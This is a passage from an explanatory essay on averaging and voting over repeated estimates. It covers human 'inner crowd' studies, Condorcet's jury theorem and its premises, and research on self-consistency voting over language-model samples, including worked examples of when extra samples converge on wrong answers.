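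Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when the student simply guessed again, and by 4.1 points with the instruction to doubt. Averaging a student's first guess with that of a random fellow student improved accuracy by 7.1 points, so a doubting second guess helped a little over half as much as another person's guess. Of the 50 students, 36 improved with the doubting second guess and 12 got worse.

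The explanation is how often two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which lets their errors cancel. This happened for 7.9% of the repeated guesses, 13.6% of the doubting ones and 17.6% of the pairs from different students. The second guess can be worse than the first and still help. If the first is ten years too late, the average improves on it whenever the second is between thirty years too early and ten years too late.

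The students told to doubt also had a different incentive, since only the better of their two guesses counted towards a prize. Herzog and Hertwig ran another group that simply guessed again under the same prize rule, and it still gained only 0.7 points.

White and Antonakis raised a more serious objection in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* (2013). Students who received no instruction often repeated their first answer exactly. Herzog and Hertwig had scored each student by the median gain over the 40 questions, so anyone who repeated more than half of the answers scored zero, even if their changed answers helped a lot. The difference between the groups disappeared with measures that don't depend on the number of repeated answers. White and Antonakis concluded that the instruction makes people change their answers more often without making the averages more accurate.

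The dispute is about the instruction, not about whether averaging one person's estimates (the "inner crowd") helps. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight studies that found a gain from such averaging, including their critics' own.

### Thirty estimates from one model

Many of the questions in these experiments would be a poor test for a language model. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) first tried historical dates and celebrities' ages, but the models had memorized the answers or looked them up. They instead used five rough-estimate problems, such as how many units of blood people donate each day, and three predictions based on unnamed companies' past figures. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each question 30 times, requesting a number and a range without explanation.

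The table covers six of the eight questions. In each cell, the first figure is the average error of a single estimate as a percentage of the true value, and the second is the error of the mean of all 30.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 18.8 → 14.3 | 28.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 5.8 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 135.2 → 126.3 | 420.6 → 403.1 | 41.6 → 40.7 |
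| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 42.2 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 13.1 | 88.0 → 85.8 |
| Units of blood donated daily | 20.1 → 9.4 | 17.2 → 1.1 | 64.7 → 54.8 |
| Amazon's average share price in 2024 | 17.7 → 15.9 | 25.9 → 25.6 | 22.6 → 22.6 |
| Disney+ subscribers in late 2024 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 2.5 → 0.8 |

The mean was never worse than the typical estimate, but this is mathematically guaranteed, so only the size of the gains is informative. Most were small. Across all 24 combinations of model and question, the median reduction in error was 3.6 percentage points. The largest was 17.6 points, for the cost of a hypothetical subway rebuilding. The mean was still 403% too high, though the "true" cost is itself an estimate. The abstract reports reductions of up to 37 points, but that figure comes from pooling the three models, so it shows the effect of combining different minds.

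Two cells show the extremes. Gemini's estimates of blood donations had a standard deviation of about a quarter of the true value, but they were centered near it, so averaging removed almost all of the error. Claude's estimates of Amazon's share price had a standard deviation of less than $7, but their mean was about $143 when the true figure was about $185. Averaging made no difference, which is possible only if all 30 estimates were too low. Scatter made up less than 3% of their squared error, so no number of extra samples would have helped much.

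Someone without the true figures could not have told these cases apart, and might well have trusted Claude's 30 closely matching estimates more than Gemini's.

An earlier study suggests that averaging helps weak models most, because it protects against absurd answers. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) drew 30 samples per question from ten models released in 2023 and 2024. They asked how many marbles and other small objects fit into various containers, what company revenues and other figures would be in 2024, and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each state. They compared the median of the samples with their mean, the majority vote and the single greedy answer. The median was usually best or tied for best.

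One question was about Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, which turned out to be $21.3 billion. Mistral-7B answered 0 in nine of 30 samples, on the grounds that nobody could know. This was the most common answer, so the vote returned 0, whereas the estimate nearest the median was $25.7 billion. Extreme answers can distort a mean. When another Mistral model estimated how many marbles fill a measuring cup, where the right answer was 62, its 30 answers were all different and ran from 0 to 73,384.

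For GPT-4, probably the strongest of the ten models, the median was barely more accurate than the greedy answer. The average error fell from 104% to 100% of the true value on the container questions and, to the nearest percentage point, stayed the same on the other two sets.

The election forecasts also show the effect of a shared bias. Donald Trump won 312 electoral votes, but the samples from a small Llama 2 model leaned towards the Democrats, and no way of combining them could correct for that. The medians gave him 194 votes, the mean 191, the greedy answers 176 and the majority vote 148.

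For the container questions, Chuang and colleagues also collected guesses from 230 students. The median of the students' guesses had an average error of 57%. The median of a model's own samples had a slightly lower error than the students' for three of the ten models and a higher error for the other seven.

### Several estimates in one reply

A model can also produce an inner crowd in a single reply, which saves running it many times. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five weighted estimates at once and took the weighted mean. One question was how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. At least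 in this case, the five estimates look more like a range around one opinion than five separate opinions.

The main study tested for familiar errors of human judgment, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Of 45 tests that Jhang registered in advance, 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum he had set for practical importance, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, asking for five estimates moved its answer 10.7 points further from 100%. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer moved 4.2 points closer.

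The results for irrelevant numbers were just as mixed. Jhang measured their effect on estimates on a scale where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved as much as the number did. Asking for five estimates instead of one lowered the effect from 0.95 to 0.34 for the small model Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, separated the effects of the different requests. One set of problems required updating a probability given new evidence, and the other required combining percentages worded as either success rates or failure rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

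| What the prompt asked for | Updating a probability | Positive or negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

When asked for several estimates, models did worse on the probability problems but better on the wording problems. Most of the improvement on wording came from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Weighted estimates were far less reliable than step-by-step arithmetic. When Jhang left out one model at a time, their effect ranged from 10.2 points better to 2.8 points worse.

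A model can calculate exact solutions to these problems, so they are a weak test of an inner crowd, which should help most when knowledge is vague. The format also differs from the human experiments because a model writes each of the five estimates with the earlier ones in its context. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent, and Jhang doesn't assume that the estimates work like guesses a person makes at different times.

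### Is a fresh sample like a second guess?

Separate samples from a model come closer to what Vul and Pashler proposed, which is that repeated guesses are draws from an internal distribution. That distribution is a theory about people, supported mainly by a modest gain from averaging their guesses, but a model has one because its software samples each token from a probability distribution. Fresh samples from the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so the formula for bias and variance applies to them exactly.

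A model has one advantage over a person when answering the same question twice. People remember their first guess, which pulls the second towards it, and much of that influence took weeks to fade for the casino players. A model generates a fresh sample without any record of the earlier ones, so waiting between samples makes no difference. Asking again within the same conversation is different, because the first answer is then part of the text that the model continues.

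Telling the model to doubt its first guess also requires it to see that guess so it can argue against it, which means the two answers are no longer independent. But the second answer comes from a different distribution, which might have a different bias. That could move the average closer to the truth or further away.

People can also learn between guesses. In the 2013 casino competition, the second guesses had a mean squared error of 2.73 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 3.12 for the first, perhaps because players had thought of a better way to judge the volume of the glass. A model's thirtieth fresh sample has the same expected error as its first, so any improvement has to come from averaging.

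The amount of scatter also depends partly on the model's settings, so the gains from averaging are easy to exaggerate. Suppose Anna were a model, and a higher temperature doubled her variance from 36 to 72 without changing her bias of 10. Averaging ten samples would now cut the expected squared error by about 65 instead of 32, so the method would look twice as effective. Yet the final error would be slightly higher, at 107.2 instead of 103.6. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of crowds made up of different models, accordingly defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not mere spread among the estimates. It is fairest to compare an average of samples with the model's best single answer, which may be the one at temperature zero.

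A model might do better than a person at this. Chuang and colleagues point out that a model learns from text by many people and may have absorbed their different ways of looking at a question. If each sample drew on a different one, some of the biases that differ between people would also differ between samples, and averaging would cancel them. Gemini's estimates of blood donations fit this idea, but Claude's estimates of Amazon's share price don't. Brenne and Meske didn't put their questions to people, so their results can't show how many people it would take to match a model's 30 estimates.

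All of these calculations require averaging the answers. Answers such as "yes" and "no" or two medical diagnoses can't be averaged, so people take a vote among the model's answers instead. The part of the error that more samples can't remove then depends on which answer the model is most likely to give.

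## What does the vote converge to as samples are added?

The best-known result about majority votes, which the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785, is that a majority of many voters is almost always right if two premises hold. A model's samples rarely satisfy both.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides (a disputed assumption for moral questions). Condorcet's first premise is independence: whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. His second is competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above ½. If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. For an odd number $n$ of voters, it is

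$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%. In a large enough group, even a tiny advantage over chance makes the majority almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that the majority of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would be correct with probability 0.99999999987, which they regard as a reason to doubt the premises behind the calculation.

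The probability approaches 1 because votes that satisfy both premises behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the right answer with probability $p$. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches $p$ as votes are added. Since $p$ is above ½, the correct votes almost certainly form a majority once there are enough votes.

To see why the probability rises along the way, add two voters to a group of $2m+1$. They can change the result only if the right answer was one vote ahead or one vote behind. If it was behind, both newcomers must be right to rescue it, and if it was ahead, both must be wrong to sink it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the net change in the probability of a correct majority as

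$$\binom{2m+1}{m+1} \, [p(1-p)]^{m+1} \, (2p-1).$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so every extra pair of voters makes the majority more accurate when $p$ is above ½ and less accurate when $p$ is below ½. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

### How voters who never meet share a mistake

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, without letting them confer. All the advisers read the same figures. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong together. They may also rely on the same mistaken theory, or have headaches from the same bad weather. Anything that affects several votes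 like this is a common cause, and it makes the votes correlated even though no adviser has heard another's opinion.

The most important common cause of jurors' votes is the evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of a crime scene where the wind has blown in an innocent person's hair. Every juror hears about the same hair, and adding jurors doesn't add evidence. Someone who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit can infer that the evidence is misleading, and should expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the defendant's guilt, the first ten wouldn't help predict the eleventh.

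Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's verdict. But even an ideal observer gets the case wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct verdict converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

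Unanimity doesn't get around this limit. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time in either case. Even if a jury of ten million votes unanimously to convict, the probability of guilt is still only 90%, which is too low if the court requires 95%.

### Restoring independence and losing competence

Holding the common causes fixed makes the votes independent again. Once we know the banks' figures, the theories and the weather, we learn nothing more about one adviser's vote from another's. But the competence premise may then fail, because economists who are right about most yes-or-no questions in economics can still be wrong more often than not when the figures are misleading.

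The two premises are therefore hard to justify together. Independence is plausible if the description of a problem includes nearly everything the voters share, while competence is plausible if the description leaves most of it out. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no notion of probability justifies both.

In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, easy and difficult problems are equally common. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on an easy problem and 0.49 on a difficult one, so a single voter is right 74% of the time. A majority vote among a very large number of voters gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time. The decline takes many voters because 0.49 is so close to 0.5. On difficult problems, a majority vote among 101 voters is still right about 42%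 of the time, and one among 10,001 voters is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem with weaker premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Let $x$ stand for the facts that all the voters share, and $p_x$ for the probability that a voter is right given those facts. The votes have to be independent given $x$. Voters may do badly under some facts, provided that they do well at least as often: for every positive $\varepsilon$, $p_x$ must equal ½ + $\varepsilon$ at least as often as it equals ½ − $\varepsilon$. The probability of a correct majority then never falls as the group grows, and it converges to

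$$\Pr\left(p_x > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(p_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As more advisers vote, the chance that their majority is right approaches the chance that the facts they share favour the right answer, plus half the chance that those facts are neutral. If the shared facts favour the right answer on 80% of problems and mislead the advisers on the other 20%, the majority will be right at most 80% of the time.

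The example with 0.99 and 0.49 doesn't satisfy the new competence premise, because $p_x$ is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51. This is why larger groups can do worse in that example. The formula for the limit doesn't depend on that premise, so it still holds and gives 50%.

### When the voters are samples

Fresh samples are independent once the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are fixed. The prompt and weights determine how likely each answer is, so for any one question $p_x$ is the probability that a sample is right. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate runs of 256 samples per problem. After they allowed for chance, a problem's success rate hardly changed from run to run, and the remaining correlation between samples on the same problem was about 0.0007.

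By the law of large numbers, the vote converges to the modal answer, which is the answer the model is most likely to give. Over a set of questions, the vote's accuracy converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. When the modal answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this problem in small models on hard science questions.

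Dietrich and List's jury converges to the best interpretation of the evidence because each juror usually interprets it well. A model's samples may not meet this condition, so its modal answer may be a poor interpretation of what it learned in training, even if the training text contained everything needed for the right answer.

More voters can also help by bringing new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If the tests are independent given whether the patient has the virus, enough of them will settle the question, but some feature of the patient's body might make them all unreliable. Drawing another sample is more like asking one doctor to look at the same test result again. A sample could bring new evidence if the model looked something up or ran an experiment while answering, but not if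 the model only reasoned about the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them, each sample is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 40, with probability 0.3. One sample per question then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% on average. The table shows the percentage of questions the model gets right by voting, and the percentage Condorcet's formula predicts for voters who are each right 60% of the time.

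| Votes per question | The 60 questions | The 40 questions | All 100 | Condorcet's formula at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 16.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| 7 | 96.7 | 12.6 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 97.9 |

With 25 votes, Condorcet's formula predicts about 85% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is about 61%. The formula assumes the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, when 60% is only its average and isn't its chance on any of them. Voting makes the model almost certain to be right on the 60 questions it usually gets right and almost certain to be wrong on the 40 it usually gets wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so using 25 times as much computing raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

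Someone without an answer key would see little sign of this. With 25 samples, the winning answer would average about 20 votes on the 60 questions and between 17 and 18 on the 40. Clear majorities would appear throughout the set, including on nearly all the questions the model gets wrong.

### How quickly the vote settles

The speed of convergence depends on the margin $\gamma$, which is the probability of the modal answer minus that of the runner-up. If a question has $A$ possible answers, a vote over $n$ samples returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

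$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2},$$

according to a proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). The margins in the worked example are 0.6 on the 60 questions and 0.4 on the 40. For 25 samples, the formula guarantees that the modal answer wins at least 98.9% of the time on the 60 and 86.5% on the 40. The actual figures are higher, at 99.96% and 98.3%.

Close questions need far more samples, because the number required grows as $1/\gamma^2$, as *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) also shows. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the margin $\gamma$ is 0.02 and $1/\gamma^2$ is 2,500. A vote over 101 samples would return the modal answer only about 58% of the time, and one over 2,501 samples about 84% of the time.

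Bay and Yearick suggest using the effective number of answers as a simpler guide to when to stop sampling. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, so it equals 4 if there are four equally likely answers. In their data from a small model on 500 mathematics problems, its median was about 13, and the accuracy of the vote levelled off by about 64 samples. But the measure doesn't directly reflect the margin between the top two answers. It is about 2 for the 51-to-49 question, even though two samples are too few to settle that vote reliably.

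### Why yes-or-no questions are harder to rescue

When a question has three or more possible answers, the right one can win even if most samples are wrong, as with Henry's bicycle trip. List and Goodin's 2001 version of the jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, covers this case by requiring the correct answer to be more likely than each wrong one, rather than requiring $p$ to exceed ½.

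By Liu's formulas, if each sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong samples all agree, a vote over three samples returns the right answer 35.2% of the time, and larger votes converge to the wrong answer. If the errors are split equally between two wrong answers and ties are broken at random, a vote over three samples is right 42.4% of the time, and larger votes converge to the right answer.

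On a yes-or-no question, every wrong sample is a vote for the same answer, so the wrong votes can't be split among several answers. Voting's success at arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that it will help with yes-or-no forecasts. Rewriting an open question as a yes-or-no one makes the votes easier to count, but it removes one of the main reasons voting works.

### When more votes make accuracy rise, fall or turn around

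In the worked example, the vote's accuracy rises up to five votes and then falls. On any single question, accuracy moves in only one direction, up if a sample's probability $q$ of being right is above ½ and down if it is below. Average accuracy across questions can rise and then fall because accuracy changes faster on some questions than on others.

Liu's formula for adding two votes, with $q$ in place of $p$, raises the product $q(1-q)$ to a higher power at each step. The product is largest when $q$ is ½, and it is 0.21 for the 40 questions and 0.16 for the 60. As votes are added, questions with $q$ near ½ therefore have a growing share of the influence on the result.

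When the number of votes rises from one to three, the 60 questions whose most common answer is right add 5.76 percentage points to the model's overall score, and the 40 whose most common answer is wrong subtract 3.36. From three to five votes, the gain is 2.76 points and the loss is 2.12. From five to seven, the gain is 1.475 points and the loss is 1.482, so accuracy starts to fall. As more votes are added, it keeps falling towards 60%, the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

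A theorem in *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) shows that the vote's accuracy cannot change direction as samples are added if the model's chance of being right is equally far from ½ on easy and hard problems. For example, if the model were right with probability 0.8 on 60 questions and 0.2 on the other 40, one sample would score 56% on average and the vote would climb steadily toward 60%. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that when the distances differ, adding voters may lower accuracy even if most problems are easy.

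Liu constructed five sets of questions on which a single sample is right 75% of the time, but voting has quite different effects across the sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five votes and with infinitely many.

| How often a sample is right | Five votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always on 3/4 of the questions, never on 1/4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Always on 2/3, 25% of the time on 1/3 | 70.1 | 66.7 |
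| Always on 7/12, 60% on 5/24, 20% on 5/24 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| 90% on 7/10, 40% on 3/10 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| Always on 24/49, 51% on 25/49 | 75.4 | 100.0 |

A small trial would be misleading about larger votes on several of these sets. On the third set, accuracy is lowest at five votes, then recovers and passes 75%. On the fourth, accuracy peaks at five votes. On the fifth, voting seems to make almost no difference in a small trial, but with enough votes, numbering in the thousands, the model would answer nearly every question correctly.

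Liu proves that the accuracy at any fixed list of vote sizes can't determine the accuracy that voting converges to without further assumptions about the questions. Even with an answer key, researchers who grade seven samples on each question can estimate how accurate votes of up to seven would be, but not how accurate a vote of 101 would be. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as it cast more votes.

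Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. Someone who was wrong on most yes-or-no questions would eventually notice, and could do better by reversing every opinion. This argument depends on feedback, which is missing when there is no answer key. In the worked example, reversing every vote would also lower the limit from 60% to 40%. To gain from reversing votes, the user would have to know which 40 questions to reverse.

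### What the effective number of samples measures

Interviewing four people from one household is less informative than interviewing four from different households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Survey statisticians account for this by calculating an effective number of interviews. Bay and Yearick apply the same calculation to a model, treating the question as the household and the sampled answers as its members.

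This requires samples to be correlated. Samples on a given question are independent, but they are correlated when the question is drawn at random from a larger set. In the worked example, a sample on a randomly chosen question has a 60% probability of being right. If it is right, the question is more likely to be one of the 60 that the model usually gets right, so the probability that a second sample on the same question is also right rises to 70%.

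Let $Y_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $s$ be the average accuracy, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two samples on the same question. Each $Y_i$ has a variance of $s(1-s)$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different samples has a covariance of $\rho s(1-s)$. The variance of the share of right answers among $n$ samples is therefore

$$\frac{n\,s(1-s) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,s(1-s)}{n^2} = \frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

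For $m$ independent samples, the variance would be $s(1-s)/m$. The two are equal when $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which is the effective number of samples. As $n$ grows, it approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

The correlation is the variance of the success rates across questions divided by $s(1-s)$. In the worked example, this is 0.06/0.24, or 0.25. Twenty-five samples on one question are then equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more samples can never raise that number above four.

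This is useful for estimating a model's average accuracy on a certain kind of question. Suppose someone can grade 2,500 answers. The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points with 25 samples on each of 100 randomly chosen questions, but about 1.0 point with one sample on each of 2,500 questions. Bay and Yearick found values of $\rho$ between 0.41 and 0.61 in the logs that Brown and colleagues released, which have 10,000 samples per mathematics problem. For estimating average accuracy, the 10,000 samples on a problem gave only about as much information as two independent samples.

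On a single fixed question, $\rho$ is zero, so every sample counts in full. Ten thousand samples would estimate how often the model says "yes" with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The estimate would be this precise whether or not the model's answers are true.

The same calculation can describe a panel of different models. Bay and Yearick report that the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made errors with an average correlation of about 0.39, so together they were worth about two independent votes. This measures how much their errors overlap, but not how often their most common answer is right.

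In the worked example, the model's vote converges to being right 60% of the time. Putting the effective number of samples into Condorcet's formula gives the wrong limit. That number has a ceiling of four in the example, and four independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, if a coin toss settled ties.

A similar effective number does not imply a similar result either. Suppose the model were right with probability 0.72 on 80 of the 100 questions and 0.12 on the other 20. One sample would still score 60%, $\rho$ would be 0.24 instead of 0.25, and the ceiling would be about 4.2 instead of 4. But the vote would converge to 80%, because the most common answer would be right on 80 questions instead of 60.

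## How often do a model's samples agree on a wrong answer?

The worked example, in which voting produces 40 wrong answers out of 100, is hypothetical. To measure how often voting produces wrong answers with real models, researchers take hard questions that have an answer key and use the key only to grade the winning answers.

Many of these studies use GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, and the question writers designed the wrong ones to look plausible, so the results probably overstate how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

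### Hurting most questions while raising the average

For *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna drew 64 samples per GPQA-Diamond question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting over all 64 samples was less likely to give the right answer than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

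Voting can hurt most questions and still raise average accuracy, because hard questions have little accuracy to lose. Suppose a single sample is right 20% of the time on six questions, where a wrong answer is the most common, and 60% of the time on four others. With enough samples, a vote will get the six wrong and the four right. It loses 20 percentage points on each of the six and gains 40 on each of the four, so average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 and 70 points, respectively.

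Voting still makes sense for someone who has a single question of this kind and doesn't know whether voting will help or hurt, because average accuracy is their best estimate of the chance of being right. But the improvement is small and may not be reliable. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to test preregistered predictions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama's results are weaker evidence than Qwen's, since Llama did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

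It would be better to vote only on the questions where voting helps, and the level of agreement among the samples seems a natural way to find them. The table shows how often the winning answer was right at each level of agreement, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Share of samples behind the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B: % right | Llama-3-8B: % right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9 (56) | 30.4 (79) |
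| 50% to under 75% | 27.7 (83) | 33.3 (84) |
| 75% or more | 52.5 (59) | 28.6 (35) |

Strong agreement among samples was some evidence that an answer was correct for Qwen, but not for Llama. Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. For both models, the rule's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64 samples, and it used about a third fewer samples.

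### How much strong agreement is worth

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses a much larger dataset of 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course drew the samples, with 50 per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

For each combination of model, prompt and test, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the winning answer was right. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so answers with more agreement tended to be right more often in every combination, but the relationship was too weak to make agreement a reliable guide.

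On GPQA-Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of the models in the main study, with an average of 89% of its samples giving the winning answer. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of its results. Of those results, 48% were wrong, compared with 52% of all its GPQA-Diamond results, so strong agreement hardly reduced the risk of error. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 42% of all results but only 28% of those with strong agreement.

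Participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (89% against 82%), though both were right on 48% of the questions. In a small test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 had higher agreement than Sonnet 4.6 but answered fewer questions correctly (58% against 63%).

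Some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. Ding tested the models on 48 questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters A to D, using the original order of the options and two random orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's winning answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were so few questions.

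The answer key may also be wrong for some questions. For one question, the key gives B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. Ding judged a minority of the GPQA questions to be ambiguous or wrongly marked, which would make the models look more confidently wrong than they are.

Independent samples will agree on a wrong answer if the model strongly prefers it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from other people's runs, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. In new experiments with five open models and a fixed procedure, the simulations reproduced nearly all of it.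 Differences between the participants' prompts may explain the rest of the agreement in Ding's data, but the new experiments can't settle this because they also used different models.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a large share of their remaining mistakes can be consistent. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. It measured consistency across changed versions of each question, such as rewordings, translations and reordered options, which is a harder test than drawing fresh samples from one prompt. About 91% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

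Only 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Most errors were still consistent, because about 90% of all the answers were. Consistency was useful for estimating the risk of an error, but checking only the inconsistent answers would have missed most of the errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend first grading a small set of similar questions to find out how many errors such a filter would miss.

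### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Most of Ding's results come from models that, unlike current leading models, didn't reason at length before answering. The open model Qwen3 lets users turn reasoning on or off without changing its weights. Comparing its two modes therefore avoids the differences in size and training that usually exist between a reasoning model and another model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, along with four other models, and drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems.

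Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random from the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In Henry's bicycle trip problem, the four wrong samples were 40, 45, 40 and 45, so the index is (2 + 2)/12, or one third. If all four had been 40, it would be 1. A high index is bad for voting because a common wrong answer is harder to outvote. The table shows the average index on five tests, including the AMC math competition and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

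| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. This could be because a reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer. To rule this out, Althoubi looked only at problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. The tenth, AMC with the larger model, had only seven. A preference for certain letters can't explain the change either, since both modes had the same weights and options.

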